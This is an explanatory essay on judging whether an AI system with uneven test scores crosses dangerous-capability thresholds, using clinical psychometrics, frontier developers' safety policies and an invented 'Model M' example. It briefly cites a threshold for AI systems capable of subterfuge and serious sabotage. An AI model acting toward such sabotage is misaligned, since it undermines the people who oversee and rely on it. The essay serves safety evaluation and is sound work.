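# Uneven Capability Profiles and Dangerous-Capability Thresholds in AI: What Clinical Score Interpretation Teaches and Where It Fails

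## Danger thresholds, test batteries and uneven profiles

An AI system can outscore human experts on some parts of a dangerous task and trail them on others. It may answer questions about the relevant science better than nearly any specialist, yet fail to detect that its plan went wrong several steps earlier. The developers of the most capable systems have promised to act once a system becomes dangerous enough, and some laws now build on those promises. Someone therefore has to decide from a mix of high and low scores whether a system has reached that threshold.

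A capability profile is the set of scores that one AI system or person gets on several tests. AI researchers often call an uneven profile "jagged."

Clinical psychologists have made similar decisions about people for decades. Their intelligence tests consist of many short tests, and hardly anyone does equally well on all of them. A decision about schooling, a disability benefit or a court case can depend on whether the overall result falls below a fixed number. Psychologists therefore developed rules about how much a score can vary by chance, how much unevenness is ordinary, and how to treat a result close to the cut-off. The arithmetic works on any set of test scores, but the assumptions behind it may not hold for an AI system because they are based on large samples of human test-takers.

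### What a danger threshold is

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share. Most of these policies began as voluntary documents, but they later served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

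Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a web page dated December 2. The policy has four thresholds, two of them for weapons. A system reaches the lower of these two if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

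Anthropic's other weapons threshold concerns novel weapons. To meet it, a system must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. This means a well-funded team could use the model to carry out, from start to finish, a project that would otherwise require one of a small number (hundreds, for example) of world-leading specialists. The comparison is with something like a world whose best AI models date from 2023.

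Anthropic's two remaining thresholds concern what AI systems might do with little human direction. One covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. The other covers automated research. For now Anthropic evaluates only research on AI itself. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, to roughly two years' worth of progress in one year, for reasons that probably relate to automation.

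Anthropic has changed its policy on what happens after a model crosses a danger threshold. Before February 2026, the policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

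OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at this level needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical capabilities create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and a model that has them needs safeguards while it is still in development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

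A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, measured against what the same novices could do without the model but with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches High in self-improvement if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

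This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the old thresholds governed the decisions of that autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeated the two alternative conditions for Critical cybersecurity capability almost word for word.

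In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions to pick out "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies." The next and latest version, 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but objected that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

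### Effects in the world, evidence from tests

Each of the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds above describes a change in the world rather than a test score: novices can make a weapon they could not make before, a company could do without its research staff, or AI progress runs at twice its previous pace. Waiting to see whether novices make a weapon would be dangerous, and so would a full experiment. Developers therefore test for parts of the capability, or for things that usually accompany it, and infer from the results whether the threshold has been reached.

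OpenAI is fairly open about the gap between test scores and capability thresholds. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI describes as measuring "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed." Each test has an "indicative threshold," a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive," which might involve expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Its finding considers the scores but also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on how to respond.

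OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of the process by which someone might create a biological threat. The results therefore form a profile, and a model may not do equally well at every stage.

Anthropic links tests to thresholds even more loosely. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead of fixed tests, it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic concedes that this approach has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. That seems right, and the drawback matters most for uneven systems, because two honest assessors can agree on every score in a jagged profile and still disagree about how much risk the scores imply.

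Tests vary in how closely they reproduce a real threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common types. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with earlier ones, for instance to show that it is weaker than a model developers already consider safe. A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model has a specific skill that experts think people now lack and would need to cause severe harm. In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators stage a large part of a dangerous scenario from end to end. For instance, they might have novices attempt it with and without the model and compare how often each group succeeds.

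Developers can use these assessments in order of effort, starting with the least demanding. For a model well behind the leading ones, a relative assessment is usually enough. If that is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment may show that the model still lacks something necessary. If no bottleneck remains, a simulation can estimate the risk itself. The Forum adds that in practice the types overlap and developers often run them in parallel.

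Unevenness causes a different problem at each step. A relative assessment relies on general and dangerous abilities tending to rise together, but the Forum warns that a model can match its predecessor on general tests while improving in a narrow field that matters for risk. A low score on a bottleneck assessment is reassuring only if the experts picked the right bottleneck. Simulation avoids both assumptions, but it is slow and needs enough human participants to detect an effect.

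Actual decisions combine different types of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company used both automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments before designating its GPT-6 Astra model Critical in cybersecurity.

### How a clinical battery works

The best-known clinical batteries are the Wechsler intelligence scales, the first of which the American psychologist David Wechsler published in 1939. A psychologist gives the tests one-to-one, usually over an hour or more. In separate subtests, the person defines words, repeats strings of digits (sometimes backwards), and copies patterns with colored blocks while being timed.

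Each subtest produces a raw score, such as the number of correct answers. The psychologist uses the publisher's tables to convert it to a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation measures spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, which on this scale is between 7 and 13, and about 95% score within two.

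An index score combines a few related subtests, such as those for working memory or processing speed. The full-scale score, commonly called IQ, combines a wider selection. Both are composites, meaning single scores made from several others, and both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The psychologist adds up the subtest scores and looks up how the total ranks among other people's totals, rather than simply averaging the scores.

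The norm group is the sample of test-takers whose results give a score its meaning. For a Wechsler scale, the publisher recruits a couple of thousand people who resemble the national population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The psychologist uses tables that compare each person with others of the same age, so a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old who get exactly the same items right on a timed subtest can receive quite different scores.

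Most published AI results are raw scores in this sense. Astra got 100% on one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that OpenAI reports, but that score alone doesn't show how a human professional would have done. The danger thresholds, though, do contain something like norm groups. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a few hundred specialists, and OpenAI's biology threshold refers to novices with the tools of 2021. The choice of group matters a great deal, because a model that looks mediocre beside a world-leading specialist may be an enormous help to a beginner.

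To compare scores on different scales, psychologists convert them to z-scores, which count standard deviations above or below the mean of the norm group:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

A subtest score of 13 gives a z-score of (13 − 10) / 3 = 1, and an index score of 115 gives (115 − 100) / 15 = 1. The two scores are on different scales but equally unusual, since each is higher than about 84% of the norm group's scores. A subtest score of 7 gives a z-score of −1, which is higher than only about 16%.

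### Reliability and measurement error

Nobody scores exactly the same twice. People guess luckily, lose concentration, or meet a set of items that happens to suit them. The standard treatment of this, classical test theory, splits each obtained score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test if practice and fatigue had no effect. Errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and the theory assumes that they are unrelated to the true score. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of obtained scores across a group is therefore the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors.

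Reliability is the share of the variation in people's test scores that comes from differences in their true scores. It runs from 0, where the variation is all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. Psychologists can estimate it by retesting the same people some weeks later, or by checking how well scores on one half of the items agree with scores on the other half.

If the true scores account for a share r of the variance, errors account for the remaining 1 − r. The variance of the errors is therefore SD² × (1 − r), and its square root is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an obtained score and the true one:

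standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For example, a full-scale score with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96 has a standard error of 15 × √0.04, or 3 points. A subtest score with a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.84 has a standard error of 3 × √0.16, or 1.2 points. In standard deviations, the full-scale score is typically off by 0.2 and the subtest score by 0.4, twice as much.

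The overall score is fairly steady because it draws on many items. The peaks and dips in a profile come from short tests, so they are measured least precisely, even though they are its most striking features.

High reliability shows only that a test gives repeatable results, not that it measures the right thing. A vocabulary test could rank people almost identically every time and still be a poor guide to who can run a laboratory. An AI benchmark can likewise be repeatable but a poor guide to the real-world effect that a threshold describes.

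### Model M

Model M is an invented AI system with invented scores. Its developer has divided an unspecified dangerous task into five components and written a test for each. The norm group is human experts in the field, so 100 is the score of an average expert rather than an average person, and the standard deviation is 15.

| Component test | What it covers | Model M's score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts and principles of the field | 130 |
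| Troubleshooting | Working out why a procedure failed | 124 |
| Tool use | Operating the software and equipment the task needs | 118 |
| Planning | Putting steps in a workable order under constraints | 112 |
| Error recovery | Noticing one's own mistakes in a long task and correcting course | 91 |

Each test has a reliability of 0.85. Among the experts, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.60. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) An expert who does well on one test therefore tends to do well on the others, but there are many exceptions, so experts too have uneven profiles.

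The developer has set the danger threshold at expert-average performance, a score of 100. Model M scores above this on four tests and below it, at 91, on error recovery. The 91 might be the only score that matters if the task tolerates no uncorrected mistakes, but it might hardly matter if a human user could catch the mistakes. Given the tests' reliability, it is also not yet clear that the model's true error-recovery score is below 100.

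## When a gap between two scores is real

Model M scored 130 on knowledge and 91 on error recovery, a gap of 39 points. Both scores contain measurement error. If luck raised the knowledge score a little and lowered the error-recovery score a little, the gap exaggerates how uneven the model is. So a developer needs to know how large a gap luck alone could produce. (A gap too large for luck may still be common among experts, which is a separate matter.)

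### The error in a gap

Each of Model M's tests has a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.85, so the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.15, or 5.8 points. A gap contains the errors of both scores. If those errors are unrelated, their variances add:

standard error of a difference = √(5.8² + 5.8²) = 8.2 points

Even if Model M's two true scores were equal, its obtained scores would differ. If errors follow a bell curve, the gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. The critical gap is therefore about 16 points for a single pair of tests that the developer chose in advance.

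The 39-point gap is nearly five standard errors, far too large to be luck. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 to 55 points. The developer can be confident that Model M is better at knowledge than at error recovery, relative to the experts, but has only a rough idea of how much better.

Checking whether the 95% intervals around two scores overlap is a common shortcut, but it is too strict for a single planned comparison. Each of Model M's scores has an interval of about 11.4 points on either side, so two intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 23 points. Model M's knowledge and planning scores are 18 points apart, so their intervals overlap even though the gap exceeds the 16-point threshold for a single planned comparison. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark by 1,853 rating points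 to 1,824, it added that the confidence intervals overlapped. That is a sensible warning about a small lead, but overlap alone doesn't establish that a lead is due to chance.

### Why two good tests can give a poor difference score

A difference score is one score minus another for the same test-taker. Its reliability is often much lower than that of either test.

The experts' scores on each of two of Model M's tests have a variance of 15², or 225. Since the reliability is 0.85, error accounts for 33.75 of this. The correlation of 0.60 between the tests means that 135 comes from whatever they have in common, such as a general command of the field. The remaining 56.25 is true variation in a skill that only that test measures.

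An expert with a strong general command of the field does well on both tests, so subtracting one score from the other removes this common part but leaves the errors. The difference keeps 56.25 of true variance and 33.75 of error variance from each test, for totals of 112.5 and 67.5. Its reliability is therefore 112.5 / 180, or 0.625, although each test has a reliability of 0.85.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the reliabilities of two tests with the same standard deviation, and let c be the correlation between them. If the errors are unrelated:

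variance of the difference = 2 × SD² × (1 − c)

error variance of the difference = SD² × (2 − r₁ − r₂)

Reliability is 1 minus the error variance divided by the total variance, which simplifies to:

reliability of a difference = (mean of r₁ and r₂ − c) / (1 − c)

For Model M's tests this is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), which is again 0.625. A correlation of 0.30 would give 0.79, and a correlation of 0.75 would give only 0.40. *The Frequency of Reliable Component Difference Scores* (Caruso, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2001) points out that if the tests did not correlate at all, the difference would be as reliable as the tests are on average.

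Even with excellent tests, the difference between two scores can be considerably less reliable than either score. Frazier, Youngstrom and colleagues (2004), in *Increasing the reliability of ipsative interpretations in neuropsychology*, give an example from the third edition of the adult Wechsler scale. Its verbal and performance IQs had reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.94, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.82, below the 0.90 that the paper cites as the recommended minimum for decisions about individuals.

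Longer tests would help, because error variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, provided the new items are as good as the old ones. But raising the reliability of Model M's differences to 0.90 would take tests 5.4 times as long, since the error variance would have to fall from 67.5 to 12.5.

Another remedy is to change the scores before subtracting them. Reliable component analysis reweights the subtests to form uncorrelated composites that are as reliable as possible. Caruso and colleagues applied this method to the third edition of the Wechsler children's scale, using its norm group of 2,200 children. It raised the reliability of the difference between verbal comprehension and perceptual organization from 0.78 to 0.88. Frazier and colleagues found a similar advantage in test results from 1,364 patients at the Cleveland Clinic.

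However, the new composites measure something slightly different from the ordinary index scores. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in the norm group. Working out the weights also requires results from many test-takers, which a developer testing a single model does not have.

### Searching all the pairs

The critical gap of 16 points applies if the developer picked the pair before seeing any scores. But someone looking at a finished profile usually looks first at the largest gap. Five tests make ten pairs. If all five of Model M's true scores were equal, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one pair of observed scores differed by more than 16 points.

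The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among the ten comparisons. Each comparison then has a 0.5% risk, which requires a gap of 2.81 standard errors, or 23.1 points. Tukey's method is based on how far apart the highest and lowest of five equally precise scores are likely to fall by chance, and it requires a slightly smaller gap of 22.4 points.

| Pair of tests | Gap | Real if chosen in advance (over 16)? | Real if found by searching (over 23)? |
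|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and error recovery | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Troubleshooting and error recovery | 33 | Yes | Yes |
| Tool use and error recovery | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Planning and error recovery | 21 | Yes | No |
| Knowledge and planning | 18 | Yes | No |
| The other five pairs | 6 or 12 | No | No |

All three gaps that survive the search involve error recovery. The scores therefore support the conclusion that Model M is worse at recovering from errors than at knowledge, troubleshooting or tool use. They do not support a ranking of its other four skills, even though those scores fall in steps from 130 to 112.

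The gap between planning and error recovery counts as real only if the developer had planned to examine it. The scores are the same either way, but searching through them gives ten chances of finding a striking gap by luck instead of one. A developer that suspects a particular bottleneck can avoid the stricter standard for searches by writing down the comparison before testing.

The correction for multiple comparisons quickly gets stricter as the number of tests grows. Frazier and colleagues calculate that a battery of 20 subtests allows 190 comparisons. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, a psychologist would have to test each one at a significance level of 0.0003. On tests like Model M's, a gap would then have to be about 30 points, or two standard deviations, to be statistically significant.

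Comparisons between AI models raise the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models require 15 comparisons. It fits one statistical model to all the scores together instead of testing each pair in isolation.

### What happened when psychologists checked

In *Difference score reliabilities within the RIAS-2 and WISC-V*, Farmer and Kim (2020) used figures from the technical manuals of two intelligence tests to calculate how reliable the differences between scores are. On the WISC-V, the fifth edition of the Wechsler scale for children, reliabilities ranged from 0.53 to 0.87 for differences between subtests and from 0.36 to 0.87 for differences between composites. On the RIAS-2, the ranges were 0.59 to 0.99 for subtests and generally 0.23 to 0.95 for composites.

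The composites have the lowest figures, even though they are usually more reliable than single subtests. This may be because composites can also correlate more strongly with each other, especially if they share subtests, and in the formula a strong correlation can outweigh the gain in reliability.

The results are better for the WASI–II, a short Wechsler test with four subtests and two main indexes. Ryan and Gontkovsky, in *Reliabilities of Discrepancy Scores and Supplemental Tables for the WASI–II*, report reliabilities of 0.78 to 0.86 for the difference between the two indexes in children, and 0.82 to 0.89 in adults. Reliabilities for differences between subtests ranged more widely, from 0.64 to 0.84 across both groups. They consider the index differences generally reliable enough to suggest hypotheses, which is a more modest use than deciding a case.

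The reliabilities in a test manual don't show whether a child's profile will look the same years later. A group of 225 children and adolescents from an outpatient neuropsychological clinic took the WISC-V twice, on average 2.6 years apart. The full-scale score had a stability coefficient (the correlation between the two occasions) above 0.80. The average coefficient was 0.66 for single subtests, but only 0.36 for differences between composites and 0.26 for differences between subtests.

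Unusual profiles rarely lasted either. The psychologists used kappa to measure how consistently a rare difference or unusual scatter at the first test appeared again at the second. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. A psychologist who had planned a child's schooling around an unusual gap would often have found it gone at the next assessment.

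Some of this instability may be real change. Children develop a lot in 2.6 years, and those attending a clinic may have conditions that improve or worsen. But their overall scores were much more stable over the same period. Similarly, among autistic children aged 11 and over who took an earlier edition of the test, full-scale and index scores were stable in the long term, but the gaps between indexes were less so.

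An AI developer can run a cleaner retest than a clinician can, because a model's ability doesn't change between sessions if the developer keeps its weights and test setup the same. Any change in the model's profile is then measurement error.

### Small true gaps

These low figures can occur even with good tests, because a difference score is reliable only if people really differ in their profiles. *Beyond classical metrics* describes the extreme case, in which everyone has the same true difference, so there is no true variation to detect and reliability is zero or undefined even with a perfect measure. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* argues against difference scores but acknowledges that they can be reliable if the tests are good and true differences vary enough compared with error.

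Suppose a developer gave Model M's five tests to a large group of AI systems, and the standard deviation of the true gaps was twice as large as among the experts. The true variance of a difference would then be four times as large, 450 instead of 112.5. With the same error variance of 67.5, the reliability of the difference would rise from 0.625 to 0.87.

The evidence so far that AI systems really differ so much in profile is mixed at best. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analyzed the answers of 29 models to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard academic questions in eight subject areas. One general factor dominated, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. In a simulation with the same number of models, the method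 detected clearly distinct subject abilities, so its failure to find them in the real data is evidence against them. However, the analysis could not rule out small differences, and model rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than a single factor predicts.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found a similar result for a different skill. It measured how well the stated confidence of 33 models separated right answers from wrong ones in six subject areas. Individual models' profiles on one half of the questions agreed only weakly with those on the other half.

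Both results concern academic subjects within a single benchmark. Model M's largest gap is between knowing facts and correcting its own mistakes in a long task. It seems plausible that systems differ far more on such different skills, but a developer would have to show this for the tests in question rather than assume it because AI capabilities are said to be uneven.

### Reliability depends on the group, error need not

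Reliability compares error with true variation, so it always describes a test in a particular group. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of a measure that can be less reliable among university students than among people of the same age from all levels of education, because the students are more alike.

Model M's tests have an error variance of 33.75. The experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 13.8, which gives the reliability of 0.85. Among a few leading AI models with very similar abilities, the standard deviation might be only 5, and the reliability would then be 25 / (25 + 33.75), or 0.43. For a mixture of weak and strong models with a standard deviation of 30, the reliability would be 0.96. In all three groups, a typical score is off by 5.8 points and the critical gap for a planned pair is 16.

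Anyone who quotes a reliability for an AI test should therefore say which systems it came from. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that its questionnaire gave nearly identical results from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965. It describes this as stability within the same 25 models, and treats whether the questionnaire's structure would hold in a new sample of models as a separate question.

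A reliability coefficient can also measure something other than what its user intends. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines the use of one language model to grade another's answers. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no grading errors. Removing all of the judge's errors barely changed the coefficient, because it mostly reflected the set of answers being graded.

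*ReasonBENCH* (2025) puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale by comparing them with the scores of all the models tested. It then separates a model's variation between runs from its variation across benchmarks. Because the scale depends on which models were tested, a model that looks uneven in one group might look ordinary in another.

This limits how the developer can use the figure of 0.625. For a randomly chosen expert with an obtained gap of 39 points, the best estimate of the true gap would be 0.625 × 39, or about 24 points, because luck usually contributes to the most extreme gaps. Model M isn't a member of the expert group, so the developer has no good reason to shrink the model's gap by the same factor.

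The test against a critical gap does not require such membership, but it does require the right standard error. So far, Model M's standard error has come from the experts, whose lapses of attention and lucky guesses may make their scores vary more or less than the model's. A developer can do better by estimating it from the model's answers.

### Error in AI benchmarks

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different set would have produced a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible ones. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, then:

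standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model scores 80% on one 100-item test and 60% on another. The standard errors are 4.0 and 4.9 percentage points. If the two sets of questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.9²), or 6.3 points. The scores thus differ by 20 points, with a 95% margin of about 12 points either way (1.96 × 6.3). Halving that margin would take four times as many questions on each test.

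That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the model may still be no better at one skill than at the other. The test with the lower score may have harder questions. Model M's scores avoid this problem because they compare the model with the same experts on every test.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If several concern the same passage or scenario, a model that misunderstands it may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in Anthropic models' scores on a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. A dangerous-capability test that asks ten questions about each of ten scenarios could likewise provide much less information than 100 separate questions.

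A model's score also varies from run to run because the model can answer the same question differently each time. A developer can reduce this error by running the test repeatedly and averaging the scores, but that doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. They estimated that even unlimited repetition could narrow a confidence interval by 23% at most, and by 14% for the median model.

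Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much larger gains from averaging, but for a different kind of comparison. When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question, so a hard question counts against both. This removes much of the error from the choice of questions and leaves mostly run-to-run variation, which averaging can reduce. Wang calculated that on a 164-question programming test, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect the difference. With paired questions and averaging, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

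A developer can use paired comparison to check whether a new model outperforms an old one. The method can't compare scores within a single model's profile, because the knowledge test and the error-recovery test consist of different questions. The gaps in a profile are therefore harder to measure than the gap between two models on one test.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to make it deterministic. Doing so can change the model's behavior and its average score, and in one of his examples it triples the minimum variance of the scores. It may not remove the randomness either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points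 at a temperature of zero.

How much of this error counts depends on the purpose of the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A danger threshold concerns the wider set, because an attacker would not be limited to the evaluator's questions.

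### Errors that more questions cannot fix

A test's format can shift every score on it. A model may do badly because it misreads the answer format or handles the testing software poorly, and adding more questions in the same format would not fix the problem. Messing cites one experiment in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

A test format's effect on the gap between two scores depends on whether both tests use that format. If the same awkward software lowers both scores equally, the subtraction cancels the error and the gap is more accurate than the formula implies. If half of the error variance in Model M's scores were common to both tests, the standard error of the difference would fall from 8.2 points to 5.8. The software would still make both scores too low, which is dangerous when a developer compares them with a threshold.

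If two tests use different formats, the resulting measurement error becomes part of the gap between their scores. A knowledge test is often multiple choice, while testing error recovery requires observing a model through a long task. Part of Model M's 39-point gap could come from this difference in format.

Open-ended tasks often need a judge as well, commonly another AI model. Messing examined a safety benchmark on which three AI judges rated 141 answers. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions cannot remove the error caused by disagreement between judges.

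More judges can reduce the standard error. Messing estimated that moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut it by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Reported error bars rarely cover all of this. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variation due to prompts and temperature, although two reported intervals for the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for computing error bars, argues that evaluators have largely treated benchmark results as exact measurements and left out error bars.

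In two applications, one to safety and one to political ideology, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. An error that large could change whether Model M's 39-point gap counts as real. If its standard error of 8.2 points were 53% too small, the correct figure would be 17.5, and the critical gap would rise to about 34 points for a planned pair and about 48 for a search of all ten. The 39-point gap would then count as real only if the developer had chosen that pair in advance. If the standard error were 70% too small, the gap would not count as real even for a planned pair.

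Both of those applications relied on AI judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, Messing found that differences between prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance. The developer of Model M can probably trust the error bar on the knowledge score more than the one on the error recovery score. All of the model's largest gaps depend on the error recovery score.

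## How much unevenness is ordinary

Model M's 39-point gap between knowledge and error recovery may be real, meaning too large to attribute to measurement error, and still be ordinary. Most people have real gaps between some of their scores because they are better at some things than others. A psychologist who treated every real gap as a symptom would find something wrong with nearly everyone. To call a gap rare, the psychologist needs its base rate, which is how often it occurs in a stated population, and even a rare gap may be harmless.

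### The base rate of Model M's gap

Measurement error gives each gap in Model M's profile a standard error of 8.2 points. The experts' gaps vary more, with a standard deviation of √180, or 13.4 points, because they also reflect true differences in skill. The 39-point gap is therefore 2.9 standard deviations. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve, about 4 in 1,000 experts have a gap between knowledge and error recovery at least that large, in either direction.

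That figure holds only for a pair the developer named in advance. About 3 in 100 experts, roughly eight times as many, have a gap of 39 points or more in at least one of their ten pairs.

| Pair of tests | Model M's gap | Real if chosen in advance? | Experts with at least as large a gap on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and error recovery | 39 | Yes | 0.4% |
| Troubleshooting and error recovery | 33 | Yes | 1.4% |
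| Tool use and error recovery | 27 | Yes | 4% |
| Planning and error recovery | 21 | Yes | 12% |
| Knowledge and planning | 18 | Yes | 18% |

All five gaps exceed 16 points, the threshold for statistical significance in a planned comparison, but nearly one expert in five has a gap as wide as the last of these. About three quarters of the experts have at least one gap of more than 16 points. About 42% have one of more than 23 points, which would be significant even after a search of all ten pairs. The average expert's widest gap is 22 points.

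These base rates depend heavily on the correlation of 0.60 between the tests. If it were 0.25, about one expert in five would have a gap of 39 points or more somewhere, and Model M's profile would be unremarkable. A developer can estimate the correlation only by giving all five tests to the same experts. Using a different group for each test would provide the means and standard deviations but would not show how uneven any one expert's scores are.

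### How uneven healthy people are

Clinical psychologists have measured how much unevenness is ordinary on many test batteries. Schretlen, Munro and colleagues (2003), in *Examining the Range of Normal Intraindividual Variability in Neuropsychological Test Performance*, gave 15 tests to 197 adults without significant health problems. The tests produced 32 scores per person, and the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores exceeded 3 standard deviations for 66% of these adults. A single extreme score could cause a gap that large, so the researchers dropped each person's highest and lowest scores and recalculated. The gap still exceeded 3 standard deviations for 27%.

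On Model M's scale, 3 standard deviations would be 45 points, more than the model's 39. But a person has far more chances of an extreme result with 32 scores than with five.

A shorter battery makes a closer comparison. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, Buczylowska and Petermann (2018) gave 444 healthy German adults aged 18 to 99 six tests of skills such as planning, finding words and judging everyday problems. After adjustment for age, the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.47 to 5.20 standard deviations. It was above 3 for 15% of the sample and 1 or less for only 4%. The average correlation between the tests was 0.25, which helps explain why so few people had flat profiles.

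Large gaps between Wechsler index scores are common too. In *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population*, Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011) simulated normal people's scores on the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the adult scale, using the correlations in its norm group. Some pair of index scores had a gap of 15 points in 49% of cases, 20 points in 35%, and 25 points in 16%. Of the simulated people, 78% had at least one subtest three points (a full standard deviation) below their own average.

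The publisher's tables make a 15-point gap look uncommon because they give base rates for one named pair of scores at a time. A psychologist who compares every pair and then looks up the widest gap in the table will greatly overstate how unusual it is. Carroll and colleagues recommend forming a specific hypothesis first and making only the comparisons it requires.

*The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability* (Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues, 2015) seems at first to contradict this, because it concludes that the spread of scores within healthy people is relatively small. The study excluded anyone with any of a long list of illnesses and injuries, which left 569 Swiss adults. It measured spread as the standard deviation of each person's 20 scores rather than the gap between their highest and lowest. The standard deviations ranged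 from 0.40 to 1.275, and only about 6% of people had one above 1. The study proposes that a value above 0.91, which 16% of people had, may reflect an abnormal condition and justifies a closer look.

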